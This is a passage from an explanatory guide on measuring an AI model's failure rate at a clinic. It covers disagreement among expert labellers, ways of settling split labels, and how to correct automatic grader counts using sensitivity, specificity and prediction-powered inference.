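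Part of the 81.8% comes from real differences in quality between replies, although the paper treats it all as noise in physicians' judgement. If two physicians both pass one reply and both fail another, they agree completely, but the difference between the replies still adds to the leftover variance. The paper's figures allow a rough correction. About 22% of pairs of physicians disagreed, and half of that, 0.11, is the variance between labels on the same case. Subtracting the 0.004 attributed to physicians leaves about 0.106, or roughly 70% of the leftover variance. The other 30% comes from the differences in quality.

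Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in which cases the physicians disputed. Medical specialty mattered little too. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of cases in family medicine and 24.1% in emergency medicine, and none of 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a reliable difference. Physicians disagreed no less on cases in their own specialty, but this is weak evidence because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had labelled.

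The wording of the criteria had a small effect. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that called for a value judgement than about factual ones, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation. A program that used simple features such as length to predict which cases physicians would dispute scored 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Programs that compared the meaning of the texts did no better than guessing. So the clinic probably can't save time by using software to pick out the conversations that need a second nurse.

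Physicians disagreed most often about replies of middling quality. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases where over 94% of the labels were passes, compared with 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a reply that splits two physicians has a 50% pass rate and so looks middling. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded each case's own labels when measuring quality, the pattern remained but explained only 3.0% of the variation.

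### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The most useful result concerns two kinds of uncertainty, one that arises when the user leaves something out or is ambiguous, and one that arises when medicine has no clear answer. Physicians had sorted some of the conversations by these kinds in a separate exercise, which gave Borgohain and Mariathas 8,526 cases to compare.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
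|---|---|---|
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Real medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because experts can agree that the evidence is unclear. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant whether a supplement prevents migraines, and the research is inconclusive. Both nurses know this, so both pass a reply that says so. If instead a woman asks which painkiller to take and doesn't say whether she is pregnant, one nurse may assume that she isn't and pass the reply, while the other fails it for not asking.

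The comparison doesn't prove that missing information causes the disagreement, because it doesn't appear to adjust for the criteria physicians used. They may have judged these conversations on more contentious criteria. Criteria about seeking context were the most disputed of seven groups, at 30.0%, followed by those about emergency referrals, at 25.8%. The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation, leaving most of the disagreement unexplained.

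The data limit how well anyone can explain the disagreements. Because 94.1% of the cases have labels from exactly two physicians, most disputes are one against one, with no way to tell which label was unusual. No physician labelled the same case twice, so some disputes may be lapses that the same physician would have reversed on another day.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest writing test scenarios with fewer gaps. This could work for invented cases. The clinic can't change what its patients wrote, but it can add a rule to the guide, such as "If safe advice depends on a fact the patient hasn't given, the reply must ask for it or cover each possibility." The nurses then wouldn't have to decide for themselves what to assume.

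### How much experts disagree elsewhere

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, disagree about as often as HealthBench's physicians. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies. Their diagnoses matched an expert panel's in 75.3% of readings overall, including 96% for invasive cancers and 87% for harmless samples, but only 48% for atypia, an abnormality between the two. This is better evidence than HealthBench's that experts disagree on intermediate cases, because the panel, not the participants, determined which cases were intermediate.

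Experts also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread slides showing atypia gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. In *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, an observer described the same breast ultrasound images three times. Agreement between readings (kappa) was 0.77 when they were a month apart and 0.56 when they were three months apart. If the clinic's nurses are similar, some of their 50 splits arose only because a nurse might label the same conversation differently on another day. Comparing each nurse's labels for the repeated conversations in their queue would show how many.

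In mental health, raters' personal standards seem to matter more than they did in HealthBench. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies by language models to invented prompts about mental health problems. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and some consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

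In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one gave more weight to culture. With three raters, one unusual rater can make a large difference, and a five-point scale leaves more room for personal standards than a yes-or-no criterion. But Jafari and colleagues make a good case that more careful reading would not have removed these disagreements, since the psychiatrists could defend their ratings.

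Experts can still agree closely when the question is narrow. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians judged whether the model had given in to a patient's pressure in 95 simulated emergency-care conversations, with a kappa of 0.94. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 replies for three qualities. Kappa was 0.80 for soothing the user, 0.69 for reframing the problem and 0.40 for endorsing what the user had said, though the last figure could plausibly be from 0.04 to 0.64. The choice of question may have explained so little in HealthBench because its criteria were all fairly similar, with disagreement between 19% and 30% in every group.

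### Clearer guides, training and discussion

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) greatly raised agreement among paid online workers who weren't experts. The workers checked step-by-step instructions written by language models for critical failures, meaning faults that would stop someone from reaching the goal. For example, one set of instructions for selling a share in an apartment left out the required 30 days for the other owners to respond.

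In the pilots, many workers either flagged every difference from a reference answer or missed obvious failures in fluent text. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.273. Chang and colleagues then rewrote the training to distinguish critical failures from acceptable differences more clearly, with five examples of the former and six of the latter. They also gave applicants a short test and kept the three who understood the task best. These three labelled 200 sets of instructions, and their alpha was 0.593.

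The improvement is large, but Chang and colleagues changed the guide and the people at the same time, so the clinic can't tell how much a better guide alone would help. The three workers were chosen for understanding the definition and would probably have agreed better even with the old guide. Agreement also depended on the question, and alpha was only 0.307 when the same study required workers to agree on where the first failure occurred. The clinic should therefore expect its nurses to agree less about the first failure than about the verdict.

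Discussion can also help. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators sorted the results of a method for explaining language models' errors into three categories. On coding problems, they agreed on 47.4% of 19 cases before discussing what the categories meant, and on 88.2% of 34 cases afterwards. The study had about 53 usable coding cases in total, so the 34 were probably new to them, which makes this better evidence than a second vote on the cases they had discussed. The samples are small, but the 95% intervals (27% to 68% before and 73% to 95% after) don't overlap. On two other datasets, the annotators started at 71.4% and 50.0% agreement, but Tan and colleagues report no later figures.

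Another option is to merge categories that people confuse. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators sorted the failures of groups of AI agents, and the overlap between their labels was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones. Agreement fell much more in *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia (B3 lesions) in preoperative breast biopsies*, where at least six of eight pathologists chose the same broad diagnosis for 65% of 40 biopsies but the same finer subtype for at most 30%.

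But the clinic should only merge categories whose problems need the same fix, so it shouldn't merge "did not ask for needed information" with "missed an emergency", even if that would raise agreement.

### Whether better agreement means better labels

Nurses can agree more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose the clinic tells them to fail a reply only if it contains a false statement. They would agree on nearly every conversation, but both would pass the reply that told a patient with a sudden headache to wait two days, because everything it said about ibuprofen was true. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues compared their annotators' labels with an independent correct answer, so their results show only that the labels became more uniform.

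Research on skin biopsies did make this comparison. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) used the diagnoses of 187 pathologists, who each read 48 samples from moles and melanomas. The study calculated what would have happened if a second pathologist had read every sample and a third had read those on which the first two disagreed. The final diagnosis was the one that two pathologists chose, or the middle one if all three differed. The study compared these final diagnoses with the consensus of three experienced pathologists.

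| Result | One pathologist | With second and third opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis too severe | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Diagnosis not severe enough | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Any error | 47.9% | 44.8% |

Extra opinions halved the overdiagnoses but did not reduce the far more common underdiagnoses. A majority vote removes mistakes that different people make on different cases. If each of three readers has an independent 10% chance of error, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if a case is so misleading that 60% of readers get it wrong, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. With extra opinions, underdiagnosis of moderately abnormal moles rose from 62.8% to 65.8%, though chance could explain that increase.

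The error rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately included many difficult samples. Extra opinions helped more in *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, where Chinese laboratories scored stains used in breast cancer treatment. Agreement with the reference scores rose from 80.9% for single readers to 90.9% with second opinions. The benefit seems to depend on whether readers make different mistakes or the same ones.

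At the clinic, both nurses passed 298 of the 400 conversations, so resolving their disagreements can't reveal failures in those. A doctor who hasn't seen the nurses' labels could read 50 of the 298, chosen at random. If the doctor fails several, the nurses share a blind spot that further discussion between them is unlikely to reveal. Even one overlooked failure matters, because each unflagged conversation represents 90 from the month.

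### Ways to settle a split

Suppose three nurses read the headache conversation, and only one notices that the pain came on "all at once". She fails the reply and the other two pass it.

Under a *majority vote*, a response passes if most of the experts pass it. Voting takes little effort and no single expert can dominate it, so it suits judgements about tone or clarity. It works poorly for rare dangers, because an outvoted expert may be the only one who saw the problem.

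In a *discussion*, the first nurse can point to the three words, and her colleagues will probably change their labels. The three experts on Elmore and colleagues' panel first diagnosed all 240 biopsies independently and agreed unanimously on 180. They settled the other 60 by discussion, over four full-day meetings that also covered other work.

In 17 of those 60 cases, the panel's final diagnosis differed from the one that participating pathologists chose most often. The panel may have seen what most pathologists missed, or its members may have persuaded each other of an unusual view. Elmore and colleagues sensibly repeated their analysis without the 17 cases, and again with the participants' most common diagnosis in place of the panel's. The main risk of discussion is that a junior nurse defers to a senior one, though this is less likely if both have already written down their reasons.

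A *senior third reader* is faster than a meeting, and one named person is responsible for the result. If she reads both nurses' reasons, she will also see the words that one of them missed. But her decisions impose her own standard, so her qualifications matter. In Piepkorn and colleagues' study, general pathologists misdiagnosed 66.2% of thin melanomas, compared with 43.5% for those with specialist training in skin pathology. The most accurate arrangement in the study used specialists for all three opinions.

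The clinic can also *keep all the votes* and record that one nurse in three failed the reply. This preserves the most information, but it doesn't settle whether the developers should change anything. Averaging the votes is worse. If three psychiatrists rate a reply 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2.3, which matches nobody's opinion. Jafari and colleagues call such averages "arithmetic compromises".

For most disagreements, the clinic should have the nurses discuss their written reasons, then send any they can't resolve to a doctor named in advance. Missed emergencies need a stricter rule. If either nurse records one, the conversation should count as a failure until the doctor has read it and decided otherwise. The doctor may spend a few minutes on a false alarm, but a vote could leave a dangerous fault uncorrected.

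### Settling the clinic's 50 splits

The nurses go through the 50 conversations together and note why they split on each one.

| Reason for the split | Conversations | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
| One nurse overlooked something | 19 | Corrects the label |
| The patient left out a fact, and the nurses assumed different things | 16 | Adds a rule about missing facts |
| The guide was unclear | 8 | Rewrites the definition |
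| The nurses accept different levels of risk | 7 | Asks the doctor to set a policy |

The nurses settle the first 43 splits themselves, failing 10 of the 25 flagged conversations and 4 of the 18 unflagged ones. The doctor settles the remaining 7, failing 2 of the 5 flagged conversations and neither of the 2 unflagged ones. In total, 12 of the 30 flagged splits and 4 of the 20 unflagged ones become failures. Both nurses had already failed 48 flagged conversations and 4 unflagged ones, so the final counts are 60 flagged failures and 8 unflagged ones.

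At six minutes per conversation, the discussion takes five hours. With two nurses at the assumed $50 an hour, it costs $500, plus about 40 minutes of the doctor's time. The result affects the clinic's estimated failure rate. The next table shows the rate that the same first labels would give under other rules for settling disagreements, weighted by each group's share of traffic.

| Rule | Flagged failures | Unflagged failures | Estimated failure rate |
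|---|---|---|---|
| Count it only if both nurses failed it | 48 | 4 | 4.2% |
| Settle each split | 60 | 8 | 6.6% |
| Use one nurse's labels | 63 | 14 | 9.5% |
| Count it if either nurse failed it | 78 | 24 | 14.7% |

The estimates range from 4.2% to 14.7%, much wider than the sampling margin of 2.5 points either side of 6.6%. If the clinic settled disagreements by discussion in March, then in April failed every conversation that any expert marked "fail", its failure rate would more than double without any change in the assistant. The clinic should choose a rule before labelling starts, keep to it, and state it next to the failure rate.

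Of the 50 splits, 34 became passes, which is enough to check whether one nurse was giving way to the other. The clinic can look at whose original label was kept. If the lead nurse's label was kept in 40 of the 43 conversations that the nurses settled together, either she is a much better judge or her colleague is deferring to her. A doctor could help to tell which by labelling 15 of those conversations without seeing the result.

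### Keeping disagreement as information

Some researchers think that settling labels discards valuable information. Borgohain and Mariathas summarise Aroyo and Welty's 2015 argument against the idea that every item has a single true label. Aroyo and Welty attributed disagreement to ambiguous material, incomplete guidelines and differences between labellers. On this view, the nurses' disagreements at the clinic are evidence about the conversations and the guide as well as about the nurses. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite Plank's 2022 paper on "human label variation", part of a body of work that treats such differences as more than noise.

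Suppose a new version of the assistant gives advice that two of five nurses would fail. If the clinic stores only the settled "pass", it can't distinguish this reply from one that all five would pass. It also can't tell whether an automatic grader that fails the reply has made a mistake or matched the judgement of a reasonable minority. Such disagreement limits how closely any grader can match the labels. Jafari and colleagues also recommend training methods that learn from experts' disagreement instead of a consensus.

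However, a decision about whether to release a new version needs one answer. Similarly, Elmore and colleagues argue that diagnostic categories impose boundaries on tissue that varies continuously from harmless to cancerous, but that a patient and her doctor still need a specific diagnosis to decide what to do. When someone tells a clinic's assistant that he has been thinking about suicide, the assistant can't reply with an average of three psychiatrists' approaches. The clinic has to choose what the assistant should do, preferably with advice from more than one psychiatrist. Nurses can then judge replies against that policy, even if they would have chosen a different one.

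The clinic can meet both needs by storing each nurse's first label and reason, the settled label, and how it was settled. It would use the settled labels to calculate the failure rate and decide on releases, and the first labels to see which failures are contested. Suppose a new version fails in 10 conversations. If the nurses agreed unanimously on 9 of them, the developers have clear faults to fix. If they agreed unanimously on only 2, the clinic should review its guide before anyone rewrites the assistant.

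## Checking an automatic grader against the experts

The nurses read 400 of the month's 20,000 conversations. An automatic grader could read all of them at little cost, but it makes mistakes of its own. A few hundred expert labels are enough to measure its error rates, just as they are for a failure rate, however many conversations the grader then reads. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of comments by scientific reviewers to check a model that judged whether two comments were similar, then relied on the model for 65,704 pairs. The weakest part of this method is the assumption that the model's error rates are the same on the pairs nobody checked.

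### Splitting the labels

Developers usually write instructions for the grader, compare its labels with the experts' and revise the instructions. After several rounds, the instructions fit those particular conversations, so the grader agrees with the experts more often on them than it will on new ones. Husain and Shankar therefore divide the expert labels into three sets. They use 10% to 20% as examples that may go into the instructions, 40% to 45% for revising the instructions, and 40% to 45% for one final test.

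The clinic's 68 settled failures aren't quite enough for this. Suppose the nurses spend nearly four more hours reading 75 conversations that contain a warning signal, and find 22 more failures. The clinic now has 475 labels.

| Set | Failures | Passes | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for the instructions | 10 | 65 | 16% |
| Tuning | 40 | 160 | 42% |
| Final test | 40 | 160 | 42% |

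All of one patient's conversations should go into the same set, or the final test will contain near-copies of cases the developers have already seen. If the developers fix grader mistakes that the final test revealed, its 200 conversations become tuning data, and the next test needs newly labelled conversations.

The grader also needs the evidence that the nurses had. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), graders without the source document reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587, where guessing would score 0.5, while graders with it reached at least 0.775. The clinic should give its grader the full trace, including any advice pages the assistant retrieved.

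### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A grader that passed every conversation would agree with the nurses on 93.4% of the month's conversations, because only 6.6% fail. AI Eval's *Trusting your judges*, the documentation for a testing tool for Drupal websites, warns about this problem and reports two rates instead of one, and the clinic's final test gives both.

| | Nurses failed it | Nurses passed it |
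|---|---|---|
| Grader failed it | 34 | 8 |
| Grader passed it | 6 | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 |

The grader catches 34 of the 40 failures, so its sensitivity is 85%. It passes 152 of the 160 good conversations, so its specificity is 95%. (Some sources, including AI Eval, treat a pass as the positive result, which swaps the two names.) On the month's traffic, this grader would agree with the nurses about 94% of the time, barely more often than a grader that passed every conversation.

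AI Eval sets the bar for trusting a grader at 90% on both rates. The clinic's grader has a sensitivity below that, but a fixed threshold is a poor guide when failures are rare. A grader with exactly 90% on both rates would find about 1,190 real failures a month and raise about 1,870 false alarms. The clinic's grader finds about 1,120 and raises about 930, and most clinics would prefer that result.

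### Correcting the grader's count

Suppose the grader marks 2,060 of the month's conversations, or 10.3%, as failures. Some are false alarms, and the grader has also missed some failures. The share it marks is

share marked = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Rearranging this gives the failure rate. Epidemiologists have used the resulting formula since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to automatic graders:

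failure rate = (share marked + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.103 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.053 / 0.80 = 6.6%

The grader therefore caught about 1,120 of roughly 1,320 failures and missed about 200. It also marked about 930 good conversations as failures, so nearly half of its marks were false alarms.

The raw count also understates improvements. If the developers halved the true failure rate to 3.3%, the share marked would fall only from 10.3% to 7.6%, because most of the false alarms would remain.

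The corrected figure is less precise than it looks because it depends heavily on the specificity, which the clinic has measured on only 160 conversations. The 95% interval for 152 out of 160 is about 90% to 97%. The formula gives a failure rate of about 1% at the low end and about 9% at the high end. Sensitivity matters much less, even though the clinic measured it on only 40 conversations. Varying it across its interval of 71% to 93% moves the estimate only from 8% to 6%.

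This is because good conversations outnumber failures by 14 to 1. Each percentage point of specificity changes false alarms by about 187 a month, while each point of sensitivity changes failures caught by about 13. If specificity were 90%, false alarms would account for nearly all of the 2,060 marks.

Lee and colleagues' basic formula for combining these uncertainties gives an estimated failure rate of 6.6%, plus or minus 4.1 percentage points. If the nurses had labelled 200 random conversations without the grader, the margin would have been 3.4 points. Using the grader therefore made the estimate less precise, even though it graded every conversation. At the same sensitivity, the grader would need a specificity of about 96.5% to give a smaller margin than the nurses' 200 labels alone.

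The same problem occurs outside the clinic. Lee and colleagues compared seven graders with people's choices between chatbots' replies on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest to that threshold. On an easier benchmark, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The best mix of passes and failures in the test set depends on the grader's errors. For the clinic, Lee and colleagues' rule suggests about five passes for every failure, close to the 160 passes and 40 failures the clinic has. With 40 of each, the margin would be about 8 points. The 30 to 50 passes that Husain and Shankar suggest may be enough to show whether a grader works, but they are too few to correct a count of rare failures.

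The grader is much more useful for finding failures than for counting them. A nurse who reads the conversations it flagged will find a failure in more than half of them, compared with one in fifteen conversations picked at random.

### When the test set differs from the month

The correction assumes that the grader performs the same on the test conversations as on the rest. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) likewise requires labelled items that represent the target and are numerous enough to estimate both rates.

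The clinic's test set doesn't represent the month's failures well. The nurses found most of their failures in conversations with a warning signal, so about 36 of the 40 failures in the test set contain a signal, while over half of the month's failures don't. A grader can detect a failure more easily when the patient has complained about it.

Suppose the grader catches 33 of the 36 failures with a signal but only 1 of the 4 without. Its sensitivity in the test is still 85%, but weighted by the month's mix of failures it is about 55%. Putting 55% in the formula would turn the same 10.3% into a failure rate of about 10.5% instead of 6.6%. Four conversations are too few to give a reliable rate, so the clinic needs more test failures without a signal before it relies on the correction. It could look for them among conversations the grader marked, but it also needs to read some that the grader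 passed, because those include the failures the grader misses.

Graders also seem to miss some kinds of failure more than others. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore, using generated test conversations of five to nine customer messages. The grader did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language. It did worst on faults recognisable only by comparing turns, such as losing track of which order the customer was confirming.

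In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic check that could block a release reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, however, the automatic grader noted suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or the confirmation step, but the grader scored 113 of those under "brand voice" because its rubric had no suitable category. Its scores couldn't have blocked a release anyway, because the check covered only crashes and a few fixed rules.

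Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover a failure rate from a check that never flags a failure. If the grader flagged no failures and had a specificity of 95%, the clinic's formula would give a failure rate of −6%. The clinic should give its grader a category for each kind of failure the nurses found, and confirm that failed conversations reach the people who decide on releases.

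### Combining a few expert labels with many grader labels

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the grader's count without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. It needs a random sample that both the experts and the grader have labelled:

failure rate = grader's rate for the month − (grader's rate in the sample − experts' rate in the sample)

Suppose the nurses label 400 random conversations and fail 24, or 6.0%. The grader fails 38 of the same 400, or 9.5%, so it overcounts by 3.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the grader's 10.3% failure rate for the whole month gives a corrected rate of 6.8%.

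The result is higher than the nurses' 6.0% because the grader marked a smaller share of conversations as failures in the sample than in the whole month. This suggests that the sample contained slightly too few failures, so the method adjusts the estimate upward. A refinement called PPI++ makes only a fraction of this adjustment, depending on how closely the grader's labels follow the experts'. For this grader, the right fraction is about half, which gives 6.4%.

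At a failure rate near 6.6%, 400 expert labels alone give a margin of error of 2.4 points. The basic method reduces it only to 2.3, but PPI++ reduces it to 1.9, which matches the precision of nearly 700 expert labels. Using PPI++ instead of collecting the extra labels would save the nurses about 14 hours of reading. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites a growing body of work that uses these methods to evaluate AI.

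*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity-and-specificity formula in large samples. PPI++ also works better when the grader's labels are worthless, because it gives them almost no weight and relies on the rate in the experts' labels, while the older formula divides by a number close to zero.

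But prediction-powered inference needs labelled conversations that represent the month, including its mix of passes and failures. Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if failures are more common among the labelled items than in the traffic. The older formula is valid even then, as long as the grader is equally likely to catch a failure in both. So the clinic can't use its final test set, which is one-fifth failures, for prediction-powered inference. It can use the nurses' original sample of 400 by applying the method separately to conversations with and without a warning signal, then weighting each result by that group's share of traffic. This only works if the developers didn't tune the grader on those conversations, so in practice the clinic would use a new month's sample.

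### How closely graders match experts now

Three studies from 2026 compare recent graders with people in different ways. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents, and used language models to label them. To check the models, two of the researchers agreed on labels for 10 items per task, labelled 90 more separately, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team tried 9 to 11 models on each task, with two to four versions of the instructions.

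| Judgement | Two people agreed | Best grader matched the settled label | Grader used for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer wanted | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Type of complaint about the agent's work, if any | 89% | 74% | 67% |
| Whether the developer complained at all | 94% | 83% | 79% |
| Type of user | 79% | 69% | 69% |

The table compares the grader with the settled labels but compares people with each other, so the grader's apparent tie with a person on the first task is misleading. When two people disagree and the settled label is one of their two answers, one of them matches it. Two people who agree on 76% of items therefore each match the settled labels on about 88% on average. This somewhat overstates the people's accuracy, since they settled the labels themselves, but the grader was probably still behind them on every task in the table.

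The graders' figures may also be slightly too high, because Baumann and colleagues chose the best models and instructions using the same 100 labels on which they report the results. They used a cheaper model to label complaints, since each judgement required reading the whole session up to that point. The finding that developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns is based on that model's labels, so the true figure could be noticeably different.

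Philipp and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their study of German medical questions. They compared each of the ten physicians with the majority view of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. They then compared nine models with the majority view of all ten. Gemini 3 Flash came closest to the physicians' average, with a kappa of 0.694 (interval 0.619 to 0.754), followed by GPT-5.4 Mini at 0.616. The weakest, Gemma 3 4B, scored 0.327. A vote among five models did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

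This is good evidence that a grader can match an individual physician on a narrow question. The answers were single medical terms that filled a gap in a sentence, and the graders had a reference answer. The clinic's grader would have to detect what is missing from a conversation without a reference answer.

The study also found two problems that overall agreement doesn't show. Five of the nine graders had also written the answers, and four of them rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than graders from other model families did. The clinic should therefore choose a grader from a different family than its assistant. All the graders could decline to judge, but the two that agreed best with the physicians never did in 19,000 ratings each, so the clinic can't rely on a grader to decline to judge uncertain cases.

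If a grader disagrees with the nurses, the obvious remedy is to write clearer instructions. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested a version of this that needs no expert labels. Five graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, applied rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations from HealthBench, and casual chat. A language model then rewrote the criteria on which the graders disagreed with each other most and, for comparison, an equal number of other criteria. The experiment took 129,770 requests, and the researchers fixed their hypotheses before running the evaluation.

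| Material | Change in agreement between graders (alpha) | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Casual chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The measure of agreement with people differs from row to row, so only the direction of change can be compared across rows. On news summaries, clearer criteria made the graders agree more with each other, but not detectably more with the experts. Rewriting the other criteria had almost no effect on agreement between graders. None of the changes for medical conversations or casual chat was significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

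Han and Kim suggest that when a model rewrites an ambiguous criterion, it has to pick one meaning without information about which one the experts intended. The graders then agree on that meaning, even if it is wrong. The medical result is weaker evidence because the model rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test items. The editor and three of the five graders were also Claude models.

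Their method is still useful for finding unclear criteria. If five graders disagree about whether a reply "asks for needed information", the clinic should ask its nurses what the phrase means and have them rewrite the criterion.

### Whether a grader can replace the experts

Many researchers argue that a grader can replace human labellers if it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a typical case. On whether a model had relied on memorisation, the grader agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.77, and pairs of experts agreed with each other at kappas from 0.62 to 0.88. Results like this on three questions led the team to use graders for the whole benchmark.

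*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical test of whether a model can replace human labellers, and found across ten datasets and six models that it sometimes can. A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), works even if different people labelled different items. It starts with several human labels for each item, replaces one with the grader's label, and checks that agreement within the group doesn't fall by more than a small allowed amount. About 100 items are often enough.

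The argument has some force, because the clinic already accepts labels from a second nurse who often disagrees with the lead nurse. It would be unreasonable to demand perfect agreement from a grader. And if labellers differ only because of random mistakes, another labeller with the same error rate is as good as any of them.

But the standard is very low where experts disagree a lot. When one of the clinic's nurses failed a conversation that had no warning signal, the other had also failed it only 29% of the time. A grader could match that rate and still miss most of the failures either nurse found. The clinic should judge the grader against the settled labels instead.

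The measure of agreement can also make the grader look better than it is. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, found that its grader's scores correlated better with people's scores than those scores did with each other. The grader had rated the best models too high and the worst too low, and this exaggeration raised the correlation. *EuroExec* rightly rejects the conclusion that the grader represented people better than a person would.

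The result depends on which people and which replies the test includes. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one grader with experts and paid online workers who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The grader's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the online workers'. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, a grader passed the replacement test on solutions written by people and failed it on those written by language models. A clinic's grader could likewise pass on replies written by nurses and fail on those written by an AI assistant.

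The most serious objection is that graders' mistakes are systematic. A grader that tends to overlook words such as "all at once" will do so in every similar conversation, and adding more graders may not help because they may overlook the same words. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine graders together provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of grader made many of the same errors.

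Automatic graders can agree with each other and still differ from experts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians and four graders judged the same 50 replies, and every grader rated replies appropriate more often than the stricter clinician did, by 14 to 32 percentage points. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three graders agreed with each other much more than three people did about how comprehensive a legal analysis was (alpha 0.41 against 0.09), yet each grader's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). The graders' agreement is therefore no evidence that they were right, but the weak correlations don't show that they were wrong, because part of the weakness must come from the people's own inconsistency.

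Some of a grader's apparent errors are on conversations that experts also disagree about, so the clinic should report the grader's results separately for conversations where the nurses initially agreed and those where they didn't. Missing 6 of 30 failures that the nurses initially agreed on is much worse than missing 6 of 10 that they initially disagreed about.

But the clinic shouldn't excuse every grader error on a case where the nurses disagreed. They disagreed most often because one of them had overlooked something, and a grader that overlooks the same thing may let a dangerous reply through. For each error, the clinic should check the recorded reason for the disagreement.

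If a grader passes the replacement test, the clinic has reason to let it take over some of the reading, mainly for narrow questions on which experts agree, such as whether the assistant named the right appointment time. The clinic should still collect fresh expert labels to find out whether the grader has started to fail. For missed emergencies, the clinic should use the grader to send more conversations to the nurses and never to clear a conversation that a nurse has failed.

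### When to check the grader again

If the clinic changes the grader's instructions or the model behind it, it can test the new grader on the conversations the nurses have already labelled, at almost no cost. But if the developers try ten graders and keep the one with the best score, they have tuned on the test set and need new labels to measure how good that grader is.

A change to the assistant requires more work, because the old labels apply only to the old assistant's replies. Suppose a new version fails just as often but writes in a style that causes fewer false alarms, raising the grader's specificity from 95% to 97%. The grader would then mark 8.4% of conversations as failures instead of 10.3%. If the clinic corrected the new figure using the grader's old error rates, it would report that failures had fallen from 6.6% to 4.3%, even though the true failure rate had not changed.

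*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The grader, Mistral Large, judged Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's, on which it did little better than guessing. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate than Qwen, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points.

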